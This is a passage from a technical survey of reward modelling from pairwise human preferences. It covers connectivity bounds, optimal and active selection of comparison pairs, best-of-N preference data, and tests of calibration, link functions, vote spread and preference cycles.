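A fitted reward orders a pair correctly whenever its margin error is smaller than the true margin. For any threshold k, that happens if the true margin is at least k and the error is below k. Hence

accuracy ≥ P(|true margin| ≥ k) − P(|error| ≥ k).

By Markov's inequality, the last probability is at most the mean squared error divided by k². Substituting the connectivity bound gives

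$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\sup_{k>0}\left[\,P(|\text{true margin}|\ge k)\;-\;\frac{D\cdot\text{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\right],$$

where D is a constant. Comp falls with the number of comparisons and rises with the flexibility of the model. Raising k makes the second term smaller but excludes more pairs from the first. With larger margins one can afford a higher k and therefore lower connectivity, and with higher connectivity one can rank pairs with smaller margins.

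The bound is easy to understand but far from tight. For Gaussian test margins with a standard deviation of 2 and a typical margin error of 0.2, the best threshold is about 0.58, and the bound guarantees only 65% accuracy. If the errors are also Gaussian and independent of the margins, the true accuracy is about 97%. The bound also improves slowly with more comparisons. Comp shrinks like 1/√n for a typical model class, so for Gaussian margins the guaranteed error rate falls like n^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as many comparisons. Maximum likelihood for a linear reward with Gaussian differences needs only 4 times as many.

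Comp also contains the inverse of the link function's slope at the largest possible margin, the same factor that weakens the bounds on the weights. Connectivity doesn't depend on the size of the true margins, so a pair that every annotator finds easy counts as much as an informative one.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of margins on their 16 synthetic items by replacing the true rewards for each prompt with evenly spaced values in the same order, which made the smallest margin 0.125. Training on labels generated from these values gave higher accuracy, mainly when there were few comparisons, and the advantage was greatest on the pairs with the smallest original margins. This fits the theory, although even spacing may also have increased the typical margin. In other experiments, accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. This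 is expected because the theory concerns the worst case over all rewards, and the true reward may not be among the hard ones.

#### A finite list of responses

When there is one prompt and a list of m responses, each with its own free reward, connectivity becomes a property of a graph. Draw a node for each response and connect two nodes with an edge whose weight is that pair's share of the comparisons. The Laplacian L of this graph is the matrix with each node's total edge weight on the diagonal and minus the edge weights elsewhere. For a vector v of reward differences between f and g, the numerator of the connectivity ratio is vᵀLv. If the test responses are uniform over the list and v sums to zero, the denominator is ‖v‖²/m. The smallest possible ratio is therefore

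λ_conn = m·λ₂(L),

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward changes no margin. Shah and colleagues' 2016 paper *Estimation from pairwise comparisons* had already bounded the error of such rewards in terms of λ₂, as Pukdee and colleagues point out.

| How annotators compare 16 responses | λ_conn |
|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | 2.13 |
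| One response against each of the others | 1.07 |
| Each response against the next, in a ring | 0.15 |
| Each response against the next, in a chain | 0.041 |
| Two groups of eight, with 1% of comparisons between groups | 0.040 |
| Two groups of eight, with no comparisons between groups | 0 |

In a chain, the estimated margin between the two ends is the sum of fifteen estimated margins, so their errors add up. With two groups, comparisons within each group show the order of its members, but only the 1% of comparisons that are between groups show which group is better.

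Judging by the eigenvalue λ_conn alone again overstates the average difficulty. By that measure, the design with two weakly linked groups would need 53 times as many comparisons as the design that uses every pair. But when rewards are nearly equal, its mean squared margin error over all pairs is only 4.4 times as large with the same amount of data. The offset between the groups is very uncertain, but the other fourteen directions are as well determined as in the design that uses every pair.

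*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* assumes that λ₂ is at least some positive constant, and its error bound is inversely proportional to that constant. Since the edge weights sum to 1, λ₂ can't exceed 2/(m − 1) for a prompt with m possible responses. With a million possible responses, the constant is at most about 0.000002, so the assumption suits a short list of options much better than free text.

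#### Linear rewards

A linear reward lets comparisons of some responses inform the ranking of others that nobody compared. Let Σ_Q be the covariance of the features of test responses around their prompt's mean, averaged over prompts. If f and g have weights that differ by v, the ratio is vᵀΣ_Δv / vᵀΣ_Qv, so

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_\Delta\,\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\right).$$

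λ_conn differs from the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Δ because it measures variation in the training pairs relative to variation in the test responses. Suppose the differences in correctness and length are uncorrelated across the training pairs, with mean squares of 2 and 0.02. If both features have variance 1 among test responses, λ_conn is 0.02, and errors in the length weight could ruin the ranking. If length instead has variance 0.01 among test responses, λ_conn is 2, the same as when the training pairs are independent draws from the test distribution. The length weight is as uncertain as before, but it hardly affects any test pair.

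If the test responses don't vary in some direction, Σ_Q has no inverse, but one can drop that direction because it doesn't affect any ranking. Connectivity, unlike the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Δ, doesn't depend on units, because changing the units rescales Σ_Δ and Σ_Q in the same way.

When test pairs aren't independent draws, Pukdee and colleagues replace Σ_Q with the difference covariance of the test pairs, so λ_conn is 1 if the training and test pairs have the same distribution. A richer class of rewards can lower λ_conn but not raise it, because the worst case is taken over more rewards. If λ_conn is low for linear rewards on frozen features, it is therefore at least as low for any model class that contains those rewards. A high λ_conn for linear rewards doesn't guarantee a high value for a network whose features change during training.

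## Choosing pairs whose differences are informative

A developer with more response pairs than money for labels has to choose which pairs to show annotators. Under the logistic link, a label on a pair with feature difference Δ adds

p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

to the information about the weights, where p is the probability that the annotator prefers y₁. With enough labels, the inverse of the total is close to the covariance matrix of the fitted weights. Each label informs us about only one combination of the weights, such as w₁ − 0.5w₂ in the worked example, so the differences in a good dataset must point in many directions. The factor p(1 − p) favours close calls. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the analogy of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

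### What margin to aim for

Suppose we know the direction of w but not its length. A label at margin m then carries Fisher information m²p(1 − p) about the logarithm of the length. This is zero at a margin of zero, where the preference probability is 1/2 whatever the length of w, and close to zero at very large margins, where annotators almost always agree. It is largest where m·tanh(m/2) = 2, at a margin of about 2.4 and a preference probability of 0.92.

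To learn the direction of w, we need pairs that differ in directions perpendicular to it. If a pair differs by z in such a direction, its label gives z²p(1 − p) units of information about the error in that direction. Since z doesn't affect the margin, the best pair is a near-tie with z as large as possible.

| Margin | Preference probability | Information about length | Information about direction, for z = 1 |
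|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.021 | 0.0003 |

With the weights (2, 1, 0.5), the differences (1, −2, 0) and (2, −4, 0) both give exact ties, but a label on the second provides four times as much information. Two nearly identical drafts also tie, but their difference Δ is so small that the label provides almost no information.

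### Optimal design and active selection

A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the weights. An A-optimal design minimizes the average variance of the weights, and a G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance of any predicted margin. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality because it requires neither a matrix inverse nor a list of pairs to predict. The D-optimal design also doesn't depend on the features' units, since rescaling a feature multiplies the determinant of every design by the same number.

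D-optimality balances learning the length of the weight vector w against learning its direction. If the part of the feature difference Δ perpendicular to w has a fixed size, the best margin m satisfies m·tanh(m/2) = 2/d, where d is the number of weights. The best margin is 2.4 for one weight, 1.5 for two and 0.03 for 4,096. With thousands of features, nearly all the uncertainty is about direction, so the ideal pairs have nearly equal scores but large feature differences.

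The probabilities depend on weights that we don't know yet, so selection proceeds in rounds. In each round, we fit the weights, choose a batch of pairs from a pool, and collect their labels. Finding the best batch exactly would mean trying every subset of the pool. Shen and colleagues use a linear approximation to the determinant, which amounts to ranking pairs by

p(1 − p)·ΔᵀI⁻¹Δ,

where I is the information matrix for the whole pool. The score is high for close calls that differ in directions where the pool contains little information. But a cluster of near-copies would all score highly and could fill the batch. Adding pairs one at a time and updating I after each one avoids this.

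One study tested eight selection rules on two datasets, using last-layer features from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two D-optimal rules performed best and were the most stable. One uses only the new batch, and the other also includes the information from earlier rounds. Entropy sampling picks pairs with p closest to 1/2, so it would select two identical responses. Another rule picks pairs with the largest predicted margins, but at a margin of 6, a label carries about a hundredth of the information about direction that it would carry at a tie.

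Comparing responses to different prompts also improved efficiency in those tests. The prompt-dependent term b(x) no longer cancels in such comparisons, so the annotator must judge different kinds of response, such as a good poem and a good proof, on a common scale.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D- and G-optimal designs account for how uncertain each margin is but not how far it is from zero. If a margin's confidence interval runs from 1 to 5, we already know which response is better. Their design therefore minimizes the largest ratio of a margin's standard error to its absolute value. Suppose each of ten pairs differs in its own feature, all by the same amount, and nine have a margin of 2 while one has a margin of 0.2. A G-optimal design that ignores p gives each pair 10% of the labels. Zhao and Jun's design gives 82% to the pair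 with the 0.2 margin, and needs about an eighth as many labels to identify the better response in all ten pairs with the same confidence.

They report better sample efficiency than existing methods on real preference data. However, the design collects the most labels where a mistake loses the least reward. It also assumes that no margin is exactly zero. In a large pool, the smallest margin could use up nearly all the labels, so a practical version would ignore margins below some threshold.

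Prior knowledge about which weights are uncertain can help too. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied a robot arm that learns from ten demonstrations and then asks for preferences between movements. Each of the two simulated scenes had four relevant features, such as distance to a person, and four distractors. The method keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features, starts afresh on poorly covered ones, and assumes weights near zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant. It then picks the pair whose label should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. With few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning. Telling participants in a user study which features to attend to helped further.

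Active selection doesn't always beat random selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used synthetic labels on 12 control tasks. The active version did much worse than the random one on two of them, which made its overall average look unfavourable. A selection rule also changes which reward the model learns if no reward fits the preferences, because it changes how often each pair occurs.

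### Halving the candidate weights

Ge and colleagues consider a developer who can request a pair with any feature difference. As in their passive setting, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Without noise, each answer rules out the candidate weights on one side of a plane, so the best pair to request is one whose answer cuts the remaining set in half.

With two features, the weights are (a, 1 − a), and a pair with Δ = (1 − c, −c) has a margin of a − c. The annotator's choice therefore shows whether a exceeds c. Suppose a = 0.7. The first question uses c = 0.5 and the annotator prefers y₁, so a must be between 0.5 and 1. The next uses c = 0.75 and the annotator prefers y₂, which narrows the range to 0.5 to 0.75. Ten questions determine a to within 0.001.

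With d features, the algorithm does this along each of d − 1 axes, until the candidates' width on every axis is at most 2ε/√(d − 1). The centre of the remaining box is then within ε of the true weights. This takes about d·log(√d/ε) questions, or roughly 41,000 for 4,096 features and ε = 0.05. Halving ε adds one question per axis. Passive learning fails when one response in every pair is better on every feature. The algorithm still works in that case, because each of its questions trades some features against others.

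As the candidate set shrinks, however, the questions approach exact ties, and real annotators answer those almost at random. The second version of the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority. If the majority isn't clear, it concludes that the weights lie close to the current plane and moves on to the next axis. Let p₀ = F(ε/√(d − 1)), the preference probability at the smallest margin that matters. The number of repeats is then about

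4·log(K/δ)/(p₀ − ½)²,

where K is the number of distinct questions and δ the allowed chance of failure. The theorem states a total of order log(1/δ)/(p₀ − ½)², but this omits the factor K, which appears in the proof.

For the same example with a logistic link and δ = 0.05, the repeated-query version needs about 60 trillion labels in total. By the large-sample formula for maximum likelihood, random pairs with independent yes/no features, each present in half of responses, would need about 13 million. Using longer feature differences could reduce the 60 trillion by a factor of up to 4,096, but that would still leave about a thousand times as many labels as maximum likelihood needs. Maximum likelihood needs far fewer because each label gives information about many weights at once, whereas the repeated-query version uses all its repeats for one yes/no decision.

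Both versions also require a pair of responses whose feature difference is a given vector. Ge and colleagues assume that one can invert φ to any precision. This is plausible when the features are the settings of a product, but most vectors in a language model's hidden layer probably don't correspond to any text, let alone to a sensible answer to the prompt. Searching a pool of responses for the closest difference doesn't solve the problem. If a million differences pointed evenly in all directions of a 4,096-dimensional space, the one closest to the given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08 with it.

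Pools work better when there are few features. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) learns the weights a user places on three or four attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, using existing reward functions to score each attribute. The method chooses the pair for which the current belief about the weights is split evenly between the two responses. After each answer, it lowers the probability of weights that disagree with the answer instead of discarding them, so one mistaken answer can't rule out the true weights.

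### Easy, hard and well-connected pairs

Pukdee and colleagues varied the pairs in three ways on their 16 synthetic items. They first varied how evenly the true rewards were spaced, and even spacing helped mainly when there were few comparisons. A developer can't change how real people's preferences are spaced, so this is more useful as a test of the theory than as a method.

In the second experiment, the researchers drew rejected responses with probability proportional to exp(α·r), with α from −16 (easy negatives) to 16 (hard negatives). To keep the target reward fixed, they drew chosen responses with probability proportional to exp((α + 1)·r). The chosen and rejected responses therefore both come from the bottom of the list at α = −16 and from the top at α = 16, which makes the term "easy" slightly misleading. Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. This shows the harm of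 comparing only bad responses with each other, or only good ones, but provides little evidence about pairing good responses with obviously bad ones.

The third experiment multiplied the true reward by a constant and used the distribution of rejected responses that maximized connectivity. This raised connectivity for every value of the constant but improved accuracy only when the constant was large. In that case, chosen responses come mostly from the top of the list, so connectivity is what limits accuracy. With a small constant, the labels were too noisy for better connectivity to help. The optimization requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have.

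They also measured connectivity on real data by training linear rewards on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct features, with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested every reward on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Average fitted margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
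| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but outperforms the two datasets with lower connectivity, whose safety-related prompts also differ from the test prompts. UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set should be close to 1, since the pairs come from the same source. The measured value is 0.0009, perhaps because covariance estimates with thousands of dimensions have some very small eigenvalues. Connectivity values are therefore safer to use for ranking datasets than as absolute measures, although four datasets are limited evidence even for a ranking.

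### Best-of-N data

Developers often draw N responses from one model and take the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either a random one of the rest (best-versus-random) or the worst (best-versus-worst). In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask which reward a model learns from such pairs, assuming that whoever picks the best response makes no mistakes.

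#### The reward these pairs teach

They first analyze simpler versions of the two schemes, in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw. Chosen–rejected independence then holds, so the reward is the log-ratio of the chosen and rejected distributions. Let q be the share of the model's responses to the prompt that have a lower true reward. If every single response is rare, a response at quantile q is N·q^(N−1) times as common among chosen responses as in the model's output. The rewards, up to a constant, are therefore

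- (N − 1)·log q if the rejected response is an ordinary draw,
- (N − 1)·log(q/(1 − q)) if it is the worst of N separate draws.

Both preserve the true order, but they depend only on a response's rank among the model's outputs. A slightly better answer and a vastly better one get the same reward if they have the same rank. The two schemes also space the ranks very differently, as the margins for N = 4 show:

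| Responses compared | Rejected response is an ordinary draw | Rejected response is the worst of four |
|---|---|---|
| 99th against 90th percentile | 0.29 | 7.2 |
| 90th against 50th percentile | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 10th against 1st percentile | 6.9 | 7.2 |

With ordinary rejected responses, the reward mostly separates bad responses from very bad ones. It barely distinguishes the top responses, which are the ones a trained policy has to choose between.

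#### How far the pairs are from independent

In the actual schemes, both responses come from the same N draws, so the chosen response is always better than the rejected one. Every pair therefore has a preference probability of 1, and the fitted reward margins grow without bound unless the rewards are capped.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the real schemes approach the independent versions as N grows. They measure the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For best-versus-random, the gap is at most c/(N − 1). When every response is rare, it is exactly 1/(N + 1), the chance that a separate draw would beat the best of N. This is 20% for N = 4 and about 6% for N = 16.

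For best-versus-worst pairs, their bound is c·ρᴺ, where ρ is close to the probability that a single draw misses the best possible response or the probability that it misses the worst, whichever is larger. If the best possible response has a probability of one in a million, ρ is about 0.999999 and the bound hardly shrinks at practical values of N. When responses are rare, the distance from independence falls roughly as 0.27/N, to about 2% at N = 16. Best-versus-worst pairs are therefore closer to independent than best-versus-random pairs, but not exponentially closer.

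The corresponding guarantee for the fitted rewards is much weaker. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, the constants in the best-versus-random proof make the bound uninformative unless N exceeds about 4,000.

#### What changes as N grows

Margins grow roughly in proportion to N. With ordinary rejected responses, the margin between the 90th percentile and the median is 0.6 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16. Coverage shrinks as N grows. Both responses in a best-of-N pair come from the lower half of the model's output 25% of the time for N = 2, 6% for N = 4 and 0.0015% for N = 16. For a finite list of responses, the graph of best-versus-random comparisons approaches a star as N grows, with the best response at its centre, and its connectivity levels off above zero. Best-versus-worst comparisons approach a single pair, which gives no information about the responses in between.

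On synthetic data with independent rejected responses, larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to connectivity, but very easy labels probably also contribute. When every response is rare, the average of p(1 − p) falls from 0.20 at N = 2 to 0.08 at N = 8, so each label carries less information.

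A test on real text used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate N answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and an existing reward model to pick the best and worst. Connectivity fell as N rose, as the theory predicted. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the larger dataset needed only half as many generated responses. Unlike on the synthetic data, small N never overtook large N. Best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random pairs when there were few pairs, and the two performed similarly when there were many.

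Pukdee and colleagues conclude that large N suits projects where labels are scarce, but that depends on whether picking the best of N counts as one label. A tournament takes N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N, and the figure they give, at most log₂ N, is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, 2,048 best-of-16 pairs would require 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 ordinary pairs that gave the same accuracy. Large N saves effort only if an annotator can spot the best of 16 at a glance, which is easier with images than with long answers, or if an automatic judge picks it.

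The model that generates the responses also matters. The margin between two responses grows with the share of outputs that rank between them, so a developer can enlarge the margins that matter by changing the mix of responses. With N = 4 and 512 pairs, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy on a safety dataset, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics, because the generator already produced mostly strong solutions.

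### A procedure for a fixed labelling budget

1. Collect responses like those the reward model will have to rank, usually from the policy in training, and estimate their within-prompt covariance Σ_Q.
2. Spend perhaps a fifth of the budget on random pairs of such responses. Fit the weights and compute the information matrix I, adding a small multiple of the identity if it has no inverse.
3. Generate several responses to each new prompt, form all the pairs, and predict p for each. Discard near-duplicates.
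4. Pick the pair that most reduces the average error variance on the responses to be ranked. With c = p(1 − p), the reduction is c·ΔᵀI⁻¹Σ_QI⁻¹Δ/(1 + c·ΔᵀI⁻¹Δ). Add cΔΔᵀ to I and repeat until the batch is full.
5. Collect one label per pair, refit, and return to step 3. A new pair usually teaches more about the weights than a second label on an old one.
6. In every round, label some random pairs too and keep them out of training. Use them to compare the selected data with an equal number of random training pairs, and go back to random selection if it does as well.
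7. Use best-of-N pairs when an automatic judge does the picking. If people run a tournament, train on all N − 1 of their comparisons instead of only the final pair, and cluster the standard errors by prompt.

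## Testing the model of the labels

A developer can also use the random pairs kept out of training to test whether the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels. Checking calibration and comparing link functions require one label per pair. Checking the spread of votes requires several labels on the same pair, and looking for cycles requires comparisons among the same three responses.

### Calibration

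A reward model is calibrated if annotators choose y₁ in 70% of the pairs for which it gives y₁ a 70% chance of being chosen, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, one groups held-out pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share of pairs in which annotators chose y₁. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

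In a dataset that stores the chosen response first, y₁ always wins, so even a perfect model would look badly calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, therefore adds a flipped copy of every pair with the opposite label. It reports calibration errors below 0.1 on RewardBench for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and slight overconfidence in the smaller models' most confident predictions. Sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 0.02 on 1,000 held-out pairs spread evenly over ten groups.

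Passing this check is weak evidence for the model. Calibration restricts only the average error at each predicted probability, as *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) notes for language models used as judges. A reward model could predict 75% both for pairs where annotators' true rate is 60% and for pairs where it is 90%, and still pass if the two kinds of pair are equally common. In an extreme case, the pooled data from three suppliers, the fitted reward predicts 50% for every pair and is perfectly calibrated, even though the pooled preferences form a strong cycle. Repeating the check on subsets, such as pairs in which one response is much longer, catches some of these errors.

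Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee calibration on larger choices, as Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. Suppose all six orderings of A, B and C are equally common, but a model gives probability 1/3 each to A–B–C and C–B–A and 1/12 to each of the others. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but gives A a 42% chance of coming first when the true figure is 33%. On RewardBench 2, where models pick the best of four responses, Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate. The link was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

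The easiest remedy for poor calibration is to multiply all margins by one constant, fitted on held-out labels. This is a simple version of the extra calibration layer that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends when an application needs probabilities. If margins have a standard deviation of 2, a thousand labels determine the constant to within about 6%. Rescaling doesn't change any ranking, so it can't repair errors that differ between pairs with the same margin.

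Another option, which takes more resources, is to train a different kind of model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a calibration error of 5.2% for its best model, against 26.7% for the baseline. But those figures are for grading single responses as bad, normal or good, and the best model had also trained on extra labels of that kind.

### Comparing link functions

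To compare links, one fits the weights under each and computes the average log-probability that each fit assigns to the held-out labels. Fitting the weights also sets the scale for each link, so the factor of 1.702 isn't needed. Taking the difference label by label is best, because both fits assign low probability to the same labels and most of the noise cancels.

The difference between the logistic and Gaussian links is small. Suppose the true link is logistic, the margins are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, and both fits have the right direction for w. The average loss per label is about 0.46, and the Gaussian link's is only about 0.0004 higher than the logistic link's. That difference reaches twice its standard error only with roughly 20,000 held-out labels. About half of the difference comes from the one-sixth of pairs with the largest margins, where a few misclicks can change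 which link fits better. A fairer comparison therefore includes a third model, the logistic link with a fitted share of reversed labels.

Even a link that clearly fits best may not describe how people choose. If annotators care about something that φ leaves out, pairs with the same fitted margin have different true margins, and the best-fitting link describes the average choice probability over those pairs. Adding features to φ can then change which link fits best.

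If a flexible increasing link predicts the held-out comparisons better than both standard links, Kallus's methods can use it, but they require more data and a harder optimization. If no link predicts better than the others, the choice hardly affects predictions for pairs like the held-out ones. It could still matter for a policy whose responses differ by larger margins than any in the data.

### The spread of repeated votes

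When several people vote on each pair, one can compare the spread of the vote counts with the binomial distribution. Suppose the reward model predicts a 70% chance that y₁ is preferred in each of 400 pairs, and each pair gets five votes. Under the binomial model, the number of votes for y₁ should have a variance of 5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.05. If the observed variance is 1.6, it is 1.52 times as large as expected. Sampling noise would typically move this ratio by only 0.07, so the binomial model fails. Setting 1 + 4ρ equal to 1.52 gives a correlation of 0.13 between votes on the same pair.

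The excess could mean that votes influence each other, or that the reward model gives the same prediction for pairs that differ. Adding features to the model helps distinguish these explanations, because it should shrink the excess only in the second case. A beta-binomial likelihood or clustered standard errors can account for either, but they widen the error bars.

Passing the test doesn't show whether individual annotators waver or hold fixed opinions, since both give binomial counts when every vote comes from a new person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what such votes leave open. Three very different populations can produce an even split:

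| Who is voting | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Would choose "no preference" if they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose y₁, half always choose y₀ | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the interface forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

For the general case, code a vote for y₁ as +1, a vote for y₀ as −1 and "no preference" as 0. Let μ be the average answer, τ the variance between people's own average answers, and α the share of answers that would be "no preference". Anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. Every combination with

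α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

fits them equally well. If 82% prefer y₁, then μ is 0.64, α can be anything up to 0.36, and τ can be anything up to 0.59. This calculation assumes that people without a preference choose at random. If they tend to pick the longer response instead, the votes don't even determine μ.

Asking the same person to judge the same comparison twice measures τ, which is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts themselves. At 82%, two people disagree 30% of the time, so if people contradict themselves 10% of the time, τ is about 0.4. Offering a "no preference" button measures α directly.

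Estimating τ and α for a single pair takes far more labels than estimating their averages. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 61,000 ordinary votes, 15,000 repeated ones and 1,000 with the button to decide with 95% confidence whether a pair's τ and α exceed given thresholds, when both lie at least 0.1 away from them. With 2,000 pairs, each labelled twice by one person and once by another, the average τ has a standard error below 0.03. People who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, so it helps to leave some time between the two questions.

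Letting people report indecision can also reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. In the simulations in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, the reduction was considerable, even when people didn't specify whether they were indifferent, with nothing favouring either option, or conflicted, with strong considerations favouring each.

### Cycles

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around any loop of responses must add up to zero. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%. Then

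log(0.7/0.3) + log(0.7/0.3) + log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.85 + 0.85 + 0.41 ≈ 2.1.

No rewards can produce this excess, since C would have to beat A only 16% of the time.

No other increasing, symmetric link would fit these rates either, because it would also turn them into three positive margins, which can't add up to zero. A smaller positive sum may only mean that the logistic link is wrong. For example, if C beat A 20% of the time, the logistic margins would add up to 0.31, but a link with heavier tails could fit all three rates.

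#### Ruling out sampling noise

With n votes on a pair, the estimated log-odds has a variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). With a hundred votes on each of the three pairs, the standard error of the sum is 0.37, so a sum of 2.1 is more than five standard errors from zero. With ten votes on each pair, the standard error is 1.17, and the same rates could be due to chance.

A dataset with many loops will contain some large sums by chance, so it's better to test all the loops together. An analyst can fit the Bradley–Terry model, simulate new votes from it with the same number of votes on each pair as in the real data, and measure how cyclic the simulated data are. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much cycling to expect from noise when the model is true.

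Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, ran this test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons among 64 models, dropped the ties, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing then used a least-squares fit to split the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder.

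The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by weighted squares. In 2,000 simulations from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, it averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% one time in twenty. Under that model, the probability of a share of at least 4.2% was 0.008. No single triangle stood out, so the evidence comes from the overall excess. The result was weaker, with a probability of 0.06, when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

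The misfit is real but small. The best possible scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison after correction for noise, which is about twice the difference between the logistic and Gaussian links in the example above.

#### From models to responses

Arena compares models, whereas a reward model scores single responses. Each Arena win rate averages over many prompts and voters, so models can form a cycle even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly for the responses to each prompt. For example, one model may beat another because of its code and lose to a third because of its poetry. Cycles among responses to the same prompt could also cancel out in the average.

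A test for cyclic preferences can pool many triangles of responses with six votes each, which avoids the expense of collecting hundreds of votes on every triangle. Each triangle is three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, compared in two rounds. Each round has one vote per pair, and a different annotator casts each of the six votes. A round scores +1 if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, −1 if all three results are reversed, and 0 otherwise. Under Bradley–Terry, +1 and −1 are equally likely, so each round's score averages zero, and so does the product of the two scores. If preferences are cyclic, the product averages more than zero whichever way the cycles run. The test would detect cycles after about 100 prompts if the win rates around each cycle are 70%, 70% and 60%, and after about 600 if all three are 60%.

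If the cycles come from mixing data sources, recording the source and modelling it may remove them. Otherwise, one can stop using a single reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which optimizes a policy directly against pairwise preferences. Responses then no longer have scores, so comparing 16 candidates with each other takes 120 predictions, one for each pair, instead of 16.

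### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing suggests one way in which cycles could arise. Suppose the log-odds for a pair are

η + β × margin,

where β measures how much attention the comparison receives and η covers habits such as choosing the response shown first. If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, the labels follow Bradley–Terry with a rescaled reward. If β varies, the log-odds generally stop adding up.

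For example, let A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with β equal to 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C, and 2 for B against C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The majority prefers the response with the higher reward in every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. The cycle check would detect the misfit, since the log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.0 instead of 0, but it wouldn't show which response is best.

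The check can also miss a bias. If annotators favour longer responses by an amount that depends only on each response's length, the log-odds still sum to zero, and the bias becomes part of the fitted reward.

More labels don't solve the problem, because without habits they determine only the product of β and the margin. A 50% split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that annotators didn't notice. Xing proves that even if η is zero everywhere, any reward that ranks each compared pair as the majority does can fit the data with suitable values of β. If η can also vary freely, any reward can fit the data.

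Low attention also makes labels less informative. A label's information about the margin is β²p(1 − p), so if β falls tenfold, it takes a hundred times as many labels to find out which response is better. This complicates active selection, because rules that favour p near 1/2 may pick the pairs that annotators are worst at judging.

To remedy this, Xing proposes recording more than the label. In an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Xing reanalysed the data and found that a single choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold.

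These results show that response times track differences people can see. It's less clear whether response times would reveal an error nobody noticed, since an annotator who misses it may take as long as one who faces a true tie. A more direct test is to give a sample of evenly split pairs to experts, or to annotators with more time and better tools. If the vote moves well away from 50%, attention was the problem. This test costs far more per label, so it makes most sense for pairs where a missed error would be serious.

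### Annotators with different values

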